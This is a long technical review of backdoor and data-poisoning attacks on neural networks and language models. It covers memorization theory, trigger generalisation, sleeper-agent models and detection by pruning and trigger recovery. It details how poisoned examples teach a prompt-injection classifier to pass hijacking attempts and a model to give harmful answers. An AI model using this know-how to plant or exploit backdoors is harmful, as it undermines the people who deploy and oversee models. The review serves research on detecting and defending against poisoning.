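The third step is doubtful for ordinary backdoors. A dog with a white patch looks much like thousands of other dogs in the training set. If the learner groups the picture with them, the theory implies that the learner should predict "dog" and ignore the attacker's label. The argument works only if the patch places the picture in a separate subgroup, about which the clean data give no information. But all 500 poisoned examples then belong to that subgroup, which makes up 1% of the training set and isn't rare. A network might learn the label of such a subgroup without memorizing its members one by one.

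The second step is also open to question. *APEX* (2026) notes that the long tail contains both unusual but valid examples and noisy ones, and cites evidence that networks learn the two differently. A defender who monitored training might therefore be able to separate them, even though a single example gives no statistical basis for doing so.

### Poisoning rare inputs and whole subgroups

The argument applies most directly to attacks that add no pattern and instead poison inputs that are already rare. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, tested such attacks in federated learning, where many users train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server averages the results. In one attack, a malicious user labeled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes "truck". The CIFAR-10 training data contain no such planes. In another, the poisoned examples were sevens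 from Swedish church records, labeled "1". The rare input serves as the trigger in these attacks. Such inputs have a small but positive probability in clean data, unlike the sets in Manoj and Blum's definition of memorization capacity.

These attacks worked on images, handwritten digits and text when only 0.5% to 1% of users were malicious. They became weaker in all five tasks when honest users also had some of the rare examples, correctly labeled. One would expect this from Feldman's theory, since the learner no longer depends on the attacker for information about the subgroup. The attack was still fairly strong when honest users held half of the rare examples.

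The defences provide the best evidence that rejecting poison also means rejecting useful rare data. One defence, Krum, uses only the update closest to those of other users. In one experiment, the attacker and ten honest users all had images of Southwest planes, which the honest users had labeled correctly. Krum never selected an update from any of these users. Another defence, which adds random noise to the averaged model, weakened the backdoor but reduced accuracy on correctly labeled Southwest planes more than on ordinary images.

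Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the models. The backdoor was easier to insert into a wide image network than a thin one, and into text models with larger internal representations. The smaller models were also less accurate on their main task. This is consistent with the view that a model loses accuracy when it loses the ability to fit odd examples, though smaller models may lose accuracy for other reasons too. None of these experiments measured memorization scores. Attackers in federated learning can also submit poisoned updates repeatedly, so the results may not apply to a training set poisoned only once.

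In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) poisoned larger natural subgroups in ordinary training. They divided data into 100 clusters of similar examples and added mislabelled examples from one cluster at a time. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a large image network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and added as many poisoned examples as the cluster had clean ones. In the five most vulnerable clusters, which had about 180 images on average, the error rate rose by 61.6 percentage points. For images outside the targeted cluster, it rose by only 1.3 points. The effect on a typical cluster would be smaller. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that vulnerability also varied widely between subgroups of a census dataset under stronger attacks.

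Training more of the network made the attack more effective. When Jagielski and colleagues trained only the last layer of a face classifier, the attack raised error on the worst five clusters by an average of 13.2 points. When they trained all layers, the average rise was 38.5 points. In a film review classifier, the figures were 2.9 points with only the last part trained and 12.9 with the whole network trained. The architecture was the same in each comparison, so the difference came from how much of the network could adapt to the poisoned data. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn boundaries that are more specific to each subgroup. The fully trained networks were also more accurate before the attack, so they had more accuracy to lose.

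Jagielski and colleagues used a simplified version of Feldman's model to prove that some attacks of this kind have no purely algorithmic defence. Suppose the data come from *k* subgroups, there are two classes, and the learner labels each subgroup using only the examples in it. The smallest subgroup then has at most *n*/*k* of the *n* training examples. If the attacker adds an equal number of examples to that subgroup with the opposite label, the data don't show which half is genuine, so the learner has at best an even chance of returning the model it would have learned from clean data. With 25,000 images and 100 subgroups, 250 poisoned examples are enough.

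Real networks resist poisoning better than this. Even with twice as many poisoned examples as clean ones, accuracy did not fall to zero in any subgroup, probably because networks also use information from outside the subgroup. Someone who checks a varied set of test examples could also notice the attack.

An attacker who wants to change the label of an existing subgroup has to counteract the subgroup's correctly labeled training examples. A patch attack avoids this difficulty because no clean photograph contains the patch. It has this advantage even if the network memorizes nothing.

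### Where networks store memorized examples

If networks stored poisoned examples the way they store rare or mislabelled ones, where they store those examples would also matter to the dormant-neuron idea. Feldman and Zhang found evidence against the view, held by many researchers, that memorization happens in the last few layers. They trained only a new last layer on random subsets of CIFAR-100, using the features of a network already trained on all the data. Only 38 examples had a memorization score of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. The earlier layers had apparently already memorized the examples.

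Maini, Mozer and colleagues looked for the neurons involved in memorization in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023). They gave 10% of CIFAR-10 images random wrong labels, trained a small convolutional network until it fitted them, and then deleted channels one at a time until the output for a chosen image changed. This took an average of 5.1 channels for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The channels were spread over many layers, and the same layers tended to matter for both kinds of image.

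In another experiment, they reset one layer to its starting weights and retrained it only on correctly labelled images, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the layer had not been retrained on them. The other layers must have held enough information to reproduce those labels.

These results don't show that the memorizing neurons were otherwise unused, because Maini and colleagues didn't report whether the channels were dormant on other images. Deleting the channels for a mislabelled image did reduce accuracy on other training images by about 10 percentage points less than deleting those for a correctly labelled one. But their search favoured this outcome, because it chose channels that mattered for that image and little for a random batch of others. A mislabelled image may also need fewer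 deletions because the network is less sure of its label.

Maini and colleagues found memorization harder to localize for rare examples than for mislabelled ones. When they repeated the retraining experiment with unusual but correctly labelled images, they could retrain any layer on typical images alone without losing accuracy on the unusual ones. Results for random wrong labels may therefore be a poor guide to how networks memorize rare or poisoned examples.

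Training can push memorization into chosen neurons. Maini and colleagues kept some neurons active for all images and switched on a few others only for particular images, a separation that ordinary training does not impose. After they deleted the image-specific neurons, accuracy on the wrong labels in CIFAR-10 fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, while test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Most of the correctly labelled training images that the network then got wrong were ambiguous or unusual.

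*Memorization Sinks* (2025) had less success with a strict separation in language models. It let repeated texts change only one set of neurons, the memorization neurons, and other texts change only the rest. The model performed worse than a standard one even with all its neurons in place. Removing the memorization neurons also did more damage to its predictions on new text as training went on. Good performance required some neurons that learned from all texts.

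The most direct evidence of shared neurons comes from *Reason to Rote* (2025), which examined models before and after they memorized wrong answers to problems such as addition. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Its overall pattern of activity was much the same after memorization, but its output for one memorized problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18. Restoring the earlier activations removed most of the memorized answers and brought accuracy on new problems back to 100%. In this case, the model stored exceptions by adjusting neurons it already used for arithmetic.

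Results from other models vary. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) concludes that memorization is probably spread widely through a network, although it traced some of the weight changes involved in reciting text to early and late layers. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) found that memorization in image generators was concentrated in a few components near the input. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) trained models to memorize wrong labels in 12 text classification tasks and found that how they memorized them depended on the task.

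## Does the network store poisoned examples one by one or learn the trigger as a rule?

A network can fit 500 poisoned photographs by storing each one as an exception, so that a particular dog and a particular ship count as airplanes, or by learning a single rule that anything with a white patch in the corner is an airplane. Either way it makes no errors on the training set, so training accuracy can't distinguish the two.

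Testing the network on new photographs with the patch shows whether it has stored exceptions or learned a rule. If it has only stored exceptions, it still labels a new photograph of a dog "dog", and the attack success rate stays at the network's ordinary rate of mistaking other things for airplanes, perhaps 1%. If it has learned the rule, it labels the photograph "airplane", and the attack success rate is close to 100%.

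Researchers measure attack success on test images that were not used in training, so a high success rate, such as the one in the digit experiment of Gu and colleagues, is evidence that the network learned a rule. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes one aim of a backdoor attack as making the same trigger cause an error on any input. An attack that only made the network memorize the poisoned examples would count as a failure, and few people would publish it.

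The way attackers build the training set can also push the network towards learning a rule. If the original images stay in the set with their correct labels, as in the digit experiment, a poisoned copy differs from its original image only by the trigger. A network that fits both has to respond to the trigger, at least in that image.

Papers on language models describe backdoors both as rules and as memorization. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats a backdoor as a rule, a "conditional instruction" that the model has learned. Acharya, Lin and Jha call backdoors "a form of shortcut memorization" in *Investigating LLM Memorization*. That is reasonable if memorization means learning any association that has no basis in the task, but Feldman's memorization score doesn't measure that.

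### Five hundred examples with the same trigger

Feldman's score measures the effect of leaving one example out of training. For examples with the same trigger, leaving out one has a very different effect from leaving out all of them. With invented figures:

| Left out of training | Training label, with it | Training label, without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog labeled "ship", no trigger | 96% | 1% | 0.95 |
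| One dog with the patch, labeled "airplane" | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| All 500 photographs with the patch | 99% | 1% | 0.98 |

The network can learn to call the first dog a ship only from that example, because nothing else in the training set suggests that label. The patched dog's label is supported by 499 other patched images, so each poisoned example has a memorization score near zero, even though together they cause the entire backdoor.

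Feldman and Zhang's method of estimating scores would give the same result. Each of their random 70% subsets would include about 350 of the 500 poisoned examples, so networks trained without a given example would still learn the backdoor from the rest.

The scores are near zero only if there are more poisoned examples than the attack needs. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how often the attack succeeds close to that minimum. He used 546 clean examples to train a language model to classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack another system. The poisoned examples taught it to call a hijacking attempt harmless if a trigger phrase came first. Average success on test prompts rose from 39% with 17 poisoned examples to 92% with 23, or about 9 percentage points per added example. In that range, leaving out one poisoned example should noticeably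 weaken the backdoor, so the scores would no longer be near zero.

With ten poisoned examples, success was 1.7%, the same as with none. The model may have ignored the ten examples or stored them as exceptions. Success on test prompts can't distinguish these possibilities, because in both cases the model's responses to new prompts stay the same.

A low memorization score doesn't prove that the network has stored nothing about individual examples. A classifier could keep all 500 poisoned photographs and give each new photograph the label of the most similar stored one. If the patch counted heavily in the comparison, the classifier would label a new photograph of a dog with the patch "airplane", as if it had learned the rule. Deleting any one stored photograph would barely change its predictions, so each would get a low memorization score even though the classifier stores them all.

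Language models seem to both store poisoned examples and learn the trigger as a rule. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that sleeper agents, which are language models with backdoors of this kind, tend to memorize their poisoned training data, so a defender can extract examples from the finished model. The trigger still works on new prompts, however. Microsoft also reports that the model attends to the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, which fits a rule better than a store of whole examples. The extracted text therefore shows that the model stores some poisoned examples, but not that the backdoor depends on those stored copies.

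### How many bits a list and a rule take

One reason to expect the network to learn a rule is that a rule is shorter than a list of the poisoned examples. Suppose someone already has the 50,000 training photographs and needs to know which ones are labeled "airplane" because of the attack.

Listing the exceptions means picking out one of the possible sets of 500 photographs. The number of such sets is the binomial coefficient C(50,000, 500), and

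log₂ C(50,000, 500) ≈ 4,030 bits,

or about 8 bits per poisoned example. The rule needs three pieces of information:

- The patch has 3 × 3 pixels with three colour values of 8 bits each, which makes 216 bits.
- It fits into a 32 × 32 image in 30 × 30 = 900 places, so its position takes about 10 bits.
- One of ten labels takes about 3 bits.

The rule takes about 230 bits in total, roughly a seventeenth of the length of the list. Its length is the same for 5,000 poisoned examples as for 500, while the list keeps growing. With very few examples the list is shorter. If the nine pixels can have any colours, the two are equally long at about 18 poisoned examples. If the patch is a single colour, its pixels take 24 bits instead of 216, and the rule is already shorter with three examples.

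This makes it plausible that training finds the rule, but doesn't prove it. Gradient descent reduces training error and doesn't search for the shortest description of the data. A network also has no numbered list of its training photographs, so it would have to recognize each exception by its content, which probably takes more than 8 bits. At the rates Morris and colleagues measured for language models, even a network with a million weights could hold several million bits, far more than the 4,030 bits in the list. Li and Liu's analysis gives a better reason to expect the rule. Every poisoned example strengthens the response to the shared trigger, whereas the details of one particular dog appear in only one example.

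The 230 bits describe the exact patch. A looser rule, such as "anything bright in the corner", is shorter and fits the training set just as well if no clean photograph has a bright corner. The training data therefore favour a rule over a list of poisoned examples, but they don't determine how broad the rule is.

### How wide is the rule?

Early work on images found that networks learn the trigger as a narrow rule. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, showed that attacks with a fixed trigger can fail when the trigger in the test image differs from the one in training. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) attributes this to the trigger looking the same in every poisoned training example, which makes the backdoor depend on that appearance.

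Some backdoors in language models are narrow too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Related phrases such as "you are now deployed" did not trigger this behavior. But variations of the original trigger can sometimes activate a backdoor, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. Both findings can be true because a phrase with a similar meaning may share less of the trigger's text than a slightly altered copy does.

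Lelle tested the width of the rule systematically. His first trigger was a citation of one section of an RFC, a numbered document of the kind that sets out internet standards. After training, he put other phrases in front of the same hijacking prompts and counted how often the model called them harmless:

| Phrase before the prompt | 15 poisoned examples | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
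| Trigger with changed capitals, spacing or punctuation | 20% | 43% | 98% | 100% |
| Other RFCs, with a section number | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| Other RFCs, without a section number | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Other standards, with a section number | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| Section number only | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |

With 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs activated the backdoor almost as well as the trigger, though none had appeared in the poisoned data. Citations of other standards in the same format mostly failed. The model had learned to respond to the token "RFC" followed by a number, not to technical citations in general.

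Lelle suggests that the model first learns something close to the literal phrase and then moves to the more compact rule as the poisoned examples increase. But the rule may only get stronger, which would make it look wider. Suppose a prompt flips to "harmless" when its score shifts by at least 5 points, and another RFC always produces 80% of the exact trigger's shift. If the trigger shifts the score by 6, the other RFC shifts it by 4.8 and fails. If further poisoning doubles both shifts, to 12 and 9.6, both phrases succeed. The figures for 15 and 20 examples also come from one training run each, and the success of other RFCs relative to the exact trigger fell from 64% at 15 examples to 49% at 20 before it rose.

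When Lelle repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 1B and 25 poisoned examples, the model learned a different rule from the same data. In two of three runs, it responded mainly to the first word of the trigger, "per". Phrases that began with these letters triggered the backdoor 84% to 90% of the time on average, and other phrases 6% to 10%. Even a nonsense phrase that began with "perfunctory" worked, because the model's first token for that word is "per". Most citations of other RFCs failed. Both rules fit the training data equally well. Lelle cannot explain the difference but suspects that it has to do with how common each token was in the models' earlier training.

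A second trigger, a longer phrase of mostly common words that claimed an administrator's authorization, gave a narrower result in the original model. With 25 poisoned examples, it succeeded 79% of the time on average. Variants of the phrase reached 58% to 70%, depending on the run, but RFC citations and other claims of authority stayed at 3% or below. In the run that Lelle examined in detail, replacing one word barely changed the success rate, while capital letters halved it. The model seems to have used several words together because the phrase had no rare word to rely on.

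Attackers can also narrow the rule on purpose by adding counterexamples to the training data. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) includes a backdoor trained this way, which responds only to four particular words in a particular order. Wider rules produce training errors on the counterexamples, but not on ordinary poisoned data.

### The effect of a smaller adapter

Lelle also limited how much of the model could change by training LoRA adapters, which leave the model's own weights fixed and add the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. An adapter's rank is the width of these thin matrices, so halving the rank halves the number of trainable weights.

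With 25 poisoned examples and the RFC trigger, the backdoor's success rate averaged 52.8% over three runs at rank 8 and 100% over three runs at rank 32. The run at rank 16 also reached 100%. Accuracy on clean prompts was about 96% at rank 8 and 95% at rank 32, so the smaller adapter learned the task as well as the larger one but only part of the backdoor.

A shortage of storage is an unlikely cause of this result, although the result looks like good evidence for the capacity explanation. The rank-8 adapter still has about 9 million trainable weights, and the rule takes a few hundred bits at most. All the adapters trained for 200 steps, so the smaller ones may have learned the trigger more slowly. Training the rank-8 adapter for longer would help to show whether the limit is on what it can represent or on what it can learn in 200 steps.

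### Triggers that never appear in training

An image network can also respond to triggers that look different from the one in its training data. In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) poisoned training sets with a single faint pattern and tested the networks on a family of other patterns. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, the attack success rate was 99.5% for the training pattern and averaged 97.1% for the unseen ones. At this poison rate, the average for unseen patterns was at least 92.9% across five datasets and five architectures.

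The rule covered only a family of patterns that varied in certain directions. Random variations in these directions worked 75.0% of the time, and the rate rose to 93.5% when Feng and colleagues kept only those that produced similar activations in a separate network. Variations in other directions worked 10.1% of the time, which they describe as close to chance.

Feng and colleagues explain this by distance between activations instead of similarity between pixels. Images with the training trigger produce activations that cluster around a central point. Let γ be the lead of the airplane score over the next highest score at that point, and let *L* be the most that any score can change when the activations move by one unit. If a new trigger produces activations at a distance ρ from the centre, the airplane score can fall by at most *L*ρ and another score can rise by at most *L*ρ. Airplane therefore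 stays ahead whenever

2*L*ρ < γ.

With *L* = 1 and a lead of 6, the condition guarantees that any trigger that puts images within 3 units of the centre will work. Triggers that put them further away may also work. Feng and colleagues use the condition to explain their results but don't calculate *L* for a whole network, so it can't predict how wide the rule is in a given case. Variations that they spread evenly within a size limit reached 91.4%, so their results may have a simpler explanation, which is that small changes to the trigger work better whatever the network does with them.

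The training pattern was also chosen to make generalization to unseen triggers likely. Most of the other attacks in the comparison lost more of their success on unseen triggers. The experiment shows how broad a rule one trigger can produce in favourable conditions, and an ordinary white patch probably produces a narrower one.

### From one trigger to thousands

Varied triggers in the training data should widen the rule, but if the number of poisoned examples stays the same, each trigger appears less often. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off in language models trained on human preferences between answers. The trigger was anger, and the backdoored model was supposed to give harmful answers when a violent request came with an angry message, however the anger was worded.

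In Llama 3.2 1B, the backdoor's success on unseen angry messages first rose with the number of distinct messages in the poisoned data and then fell. Success peaked at 100 distinct messages when 1% of the preference data was poisoned and at 2,000 when 10% was. With 100 distinct messages at the 1% rate, each message appeared about four times.

Which messages the poisoned data contained mattered as well. Dutta and colleagues grouped the messages by their internal representations in a language model and took a typical one from each group. For Llama 3.1 8B with 10% poisoned data, the rates of harmful answers were:

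| Triggers in the poisoned data | Triggers from training | Unseen angry messages |
|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 87.4% | 51.2% |
| One random angry message | 79.8% | 53.3% |
| One typical angry message | 83.2% | 66.1% |
| 2,000 random angry messages | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| 2,000 typical angry messages | 86.1% | 85.6% |

Training on one typical message made unseen angry messages trigger the backdoor slightly more often than training on 2,000 random ones did, so variety alone doesn't produce a broad rule. After training on 2,000 typical messages, unseen angry messages triggered the backdoor as often as the training messages did, as one would expect if the model had learned to respond to anger itself.

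The rates for unseen messages probably overstate the range of messages that trigger the backdoor. A model poisoned with a rare word, rather than anger, as its trigger still gave harmful answers to 51.2% of the angry requests. It may have become more likely to answer violent requests in general. Dutta and colleagues measured unintended harm on a mixture of 50 violent requests without anger and 150 harmless ones, and this model gave harmful answers to 28.0% of them. That is about 56 answers, more than the number of violent requests, so the figure doesn't provide a baseline for violent requests alone. The comparison between rows is therefore more reliable than any single rate.

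Dutta and colleagues explain the eventual decline by how often each trigger is repeated. In their view, a model has to see a trigger several times to memorize its link with the harmful answer, and the model then extends this link to similar triggers. Memorizing individual triggers would then be a step towards learning the rule. But their selection method could also contribute to the decline. They chose from 4,700 messages, so the more distinct triggers they used, the more their selection resembled a random sample, and random samples did worse.

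### A different trigger in every image

Storing examples and learning a rule are hardest to tell apart when each poisoned image has its own trigger. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) distinguishes universal triggers, which work on any image, from sample-specific triggers, whose appearance depends on the image. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) introduced a sample-specific attack with patterns too faint to notice.

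Here a rule no longer clearly takes fewer bits than a list of the poisoned photographs. If 500 poisoned photographs had unrelated 3 × 3 patches, describing the patches alone would take 500 × 216 = 108,000 bits, compared with 4,030 bits for listing the photographs. A rule is shorter only if the patterns have something in common that takes fewer than about 4,030 bits to describe.

In practice these triggers do have something in common. Feng and colleagues point out that either the poisoned training data already contains the variety of triggers, or the same mechanism generates the triggers for training and for later use. A network could learn a trace that the mechanism leaves in every image. But success on new photographs is weaker evidence for a rule with these triggers than with a fixed patch. A network that stored hundreds of different training patterns and compared new images with them might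 find a close enough match for a new pattern from the same source.

Memorization scores could help distinguish storing examples one by one from learning a rule. If each pattern were unrelated to the others, a network trained without one poisoned example should fail to predict its label, as happens with a random label, and that example's score would be high. The scores should be near zero if all the patterns carry the same trace. Testing the network on patterns from a different generator would then show whether it responds to that trace or to any unusual pattern.

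## Does a small part of the network carry the backdoor?

A rule such as "white patch means airplane" takes only a few hundred bits to describe, so a small part of a network might be enough to carry it out. Researchers have tested this with a method from work on pruning ordinary networks: they delete most of a backdoored network's weights and check whether the trigger still works. It often does, but that alone doesn't establish where the backdoor is in the full network.

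### Lottery tickets

Engineers can often delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights without harming its accuracy. But a network that small usually learns more slowly and ends up less accurate when trained from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that the starting weights make the difference. They hypothesized that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from the same starting weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its weights happened to start at good values.

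They looked for winning tickets with iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give the network random weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete a fixed share of the remaining weights, such as 20%, choosing those closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in the copy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is as small as desired, then train it once more.

The result is a mask, a list with a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight deleted. If each round deletes 20% of the remaining weights, 10.7% are left after ten rounds and 0.9% after 21. Deleting the same number of weights in a single round takes less compute, but the tickets that Frankle and Carbin found that way had to be larger to match the original network.

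In a small handwritten-digit network with 266,000 weights, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its best validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. A ticket with 3.6% of the weights, or about 9,600, still performed as well as the full network. Three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 stayed above their original accuracy as long as they kept more than about 2% of their weights.

Frankle and Carbin ran two controls. Random subnetworks of the same size learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy the sparser they were, so it matters which weights survive. They also kept each winning ticket's mask but gave the surviving weights new random starting values. On digits, these networks fell below the original accuracy when 21.1% of the weights remained, compared with 2.9% for the real tickets, so the mask alone doesn't explain a ticket's success.

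A network that still does its job after losing 95% of its weights may have less spare capacity than it seems to, because every round of pruning includes retraining, which lets the surviving weights take over work that the deleted ones did. Deleting weights also doesn't necessarily remove neurons. If pruning removes 99% of the weights evenly, a filter with 576 weights keeps about six, so a very sparse network may still use nearly all its filters.

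### Pruning a backdoored network

In *Quarantine*, Chen and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of pruning to networks with backdoors. They poisoned 1% of the training set, usually by adding a 5 × 5 patch, either a gray square or a coloured pattern, to the upper right corner of small photographs. A third attack used a less noticeable pattern and left the labels correct.

In each round, Chen and colleagues deleted 20% of the remaining weights, reset the surviving ones to their values after the third pass through the data rather than to their original random values, and retrained the network on the poisoned data. They did not reset or retrain the network after the last deletion, so they measured it immediately after deleting another 20% of its remaining weights.

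Clean accuracy and the attack success rate both stayed close to those of the full network until about 90% of the weights had been removed. Beyond 99%, the two diverged. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with the coloured patch, the attack success rate was 94.49% while clean accuracy had fallen to 11.38%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues call a sparse network with a working backdoor and near-chance clean accuracy a "winning Trojan ticket".

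These two figures don't prove that the ticket responds to the trigger. A broken network that labeled every image with the attacker's target class would have an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%. Ruling this out requires the share of clean images from other classes that the ticket assigns to the target class. The trigger-recovery experiments below provide some indirect evidence.

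To find the winning ticket among networks of different sparsity, Chen and colleagues defined a Trojan score. Let *w* be the ticket's weights, *w*′ its weights after ten steps of fine-tuning on the poisoned data, and E the error on the training set. Then

Trojan score = max E(α*w* + (1 − α)*w*′) − [E(*w*) + E(*w*′)] / 2,

where the maximum is over all α from 0 to 1. The first term is the highest error on the straight line between the two sets of weights, and the second is the average error at its ends. Chen and colleagues expect the score to be about zero without a backdoor, because all three errors should then be nearly equal. In their experiments with poisoned data, the score peaked at the same extreme sparsity at which the backdoor outlasted the clean task. Computing it requires no separate set of clean data.

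But the score also rises in any network that breaks under pruning and recovers quickly, with or without a backdoor. The line includes its two ends, so its highest error is at least the larger of the two end errors, and the score is at least half the difference between them. Suppose a ticket has an error of 88% and ten steps of fine-tuning bring it down to 60%, for an average of 74%. The score is then at least 0.88 − 0.74 = 0.14, even if the error falls smoothly along the line.

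This may be why the score gave false alarms, showing a peak in two of ten networks that Chen and colleagues had trained without poison. Detection also failed in three of ten runs with the attack that leaves labels correct.

Fine-tuning lowered the ticket's attack success rate, although the data still contained the poisoned examples. Since fine-tuning changed only the weights, this result fits better with the weights encoding most of the backdoor than with Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern of surviving connections does. Frankle and Carbin's control, which keeps the pattern and draws new weights, would test more directly how much the pattern contributes.

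The ticket also differs from a part of the original network, because each round of pruning retrained the remaining weights on poisoned data. By the time 99% of the weights were gone, the rest had learned the backdoor about 20 times, each time in a smaller network. The experiment therefore shows that a very small network can hold the backdoor, but not that the original network held it in those weights.

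The trigger probably survived more pruning than the clean task because one fixed patch is easier to recognize than ten kinds of object. As with model size, it would be useful to compare the trigger with a harmless pattern. If the harmless pattern survived just as much pruning, we would learn from the ticket how simple the trigger is, but little about spare capacity.

### Recovering the trigger from the ticket

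Chen and colleagues also used the tickets to reconstruct triggers, with an optimization much like the one in *Neural Cleanse*. For each class, they searched for a small pattern that makes the network assign every image to that class, measuring size as the sum of the pattern's absolute pixel values. They took the class that needed the smallest pattern to be the attacker's target, because a backdoor provides a shortcut to it. The searches started from 100 images of random noise, so the defender needed no photographs.

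| Data and network | Trigger | Success of recovered trigger, full network | Success of recovered trigger, ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20s | Gray | 71.4% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20s | Coloured | 48.0% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20s | Labels left correct | 9.6% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Coloured | 33.6% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20s | Coloured | 13.8% | 98.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Coloured | 9.8% | 98.7% |

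The gain depended on the setting. The ticket gave no gain on handwritten digits, where it and the full network both produced a trigger that worked 100% of the time. On CIFAR-10, starting from photographs instead of noise raised the full network's success rate for the coloured patch from 48.0% to 72.6%, closer to the ticket's 99.8%.

The large gain on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine classes, came almost entirely from identifying the right target class. The search in the full network chose class 9, for which it found a pattern of size 13.9, but the true target was class 1. When Chen and colleagues supplied the true target, the trigger recovered from the full network worked 97.7% of the time, nearly as often as the one from the ticket (98.7%).

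The search results also indicate that the ticket probably doesn't assign every photograph to the target. If it did, the best pattern would be no pattern, with a size near zero, but the search in the ticket that started from CIFAR-10 photographs ended with a pattern of size 40.4. This result doesn't show how many photographs the ticket does assign to the target.

### Clean and backdoored tickets compared

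If a backdoor occupies its own part of a network, pruning a backdoored network should leave the same connections as pruning a clean one, plus some extra. Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning with Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, compared the connections left in each. They did so because devices in federated learning may exchange pruned networks to save memory and bandwidth, and an attacker could control some of the devices.

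They trained pairs of networks with identical random seeds, one on clean data and one on data with about 5% poisoned images, and pruned whole channels early in training. They measured similarity by the Hamming distance between masks, which counts the channels that one network keeps and the other deletes. Two clean runs gave identical masks, a similarity of 100%. With a small white square as the trigger, a clean and a backdoored ticket on CIFAR-10 agreed on these shares of channels:

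| Share of channels deleted | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 67.1% | 71.1% | 77.4% |
| ResNet18 | 67.4% | 58.8% | 58.3% |
| Two unrelated random masks | 58% | 50% | 58% |

The last row is the agreement expected by chance, calculated as *p*² + (1 − *p*)² for two masks that each delete a share *p* of the channels at random. Compared with this baseline, the similarity is much lower than it looks. When both VGG16 tickets keep 30% of their channels, they agree on 77.4% of all channels, which means that they share about 62% of the channels they keep. The ResNet18 tickets share about 30%, the same as random masks would.

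Poisoning may not cause the whole difference. The clean runs matched perfectly because Yin and colleagues had fixed every source of randomness, so the second run repeated the first. Adding 5% of harmless images would also have changed the batches and probably the masks. In a separate, fairer comparison, they divided CIFAR-10 among ten devices, poisoned three and compared the resulting tickets. The clean tickets were visibly more similar to one another than to the backdoored ones, even though each came from different photographs. In their proposed defence, the server looks for such outliers and fine-tunes them.

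The backdoored tickets kept a high clean accuracy despite the different masks. With 70% of the channels removed, the backdoored VGG16 ticket had an attack success rate of 96.69% on CIFAR-10 and a clean accuracy of 92.34%, compared with 92.60% for the clean ticket. The gap in clean accuracy was larger on CIFAR-100, where the backdoored ticket reached 63.00% and the clean one 69.91%.

Yin and colleagues attribute the high clean accuracy to "key neurons" that survive in both tickets. As they narrowed the clean ticket down to its most important channels, a growing share of these also appeared in the backdoored ticket. This is consistent with the two tasks sharing the most useful parts of the network. But the near-chance overlap for ResNet18 suggests that clean accuracy is also high because many different sets of channels can learn CIFAR-10.

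The accuracy and attack figures also come from separately trained networks. Yin and colleagues retrained each backdoored ticket on clean data to measure its clean accuracy, and on poisoned data to measure its attack success rate. The results show that the same architecture can learn either task after pruning, but not that a backdoor survives when a ticket is retrained on clean data.

### Sufficient, necessary and unused

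A part of a network is sufficient for the backdoor if deleting the rest of the network leaves the trigger working, and necessary if deleting only that part stops the trigger from working. The winning Trojan tickets are evidence of sufficiency, in a network retrained to fit into them.

Neurons that are sufficient for a backdoor may not be necessary for it, and vice versa. Suppose "airplane" has to gain 5 points to beat "dog", and a network has two separate groups of neurons that each add 8 points to "airplane" when the patch appears. Either group is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because the backdoor still works if one is deleted. Now suppose a single neuron detects the patch and passes its signal to two others, which add 3 points each. The detector is necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because it affects the output only through the other two.

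Neither property implies that the part is unused on clean data. The neuron described earlier, which outputs up to 2 on clean photographs and 10 on patched ones, could belong to a sufficient subnetwork and still help to recognize ordinary airplanes. Researchers have to check separately whether removing the part lowers clean accuracy and whether the part is active on clean inputs, because a neuron can be active without being needed.

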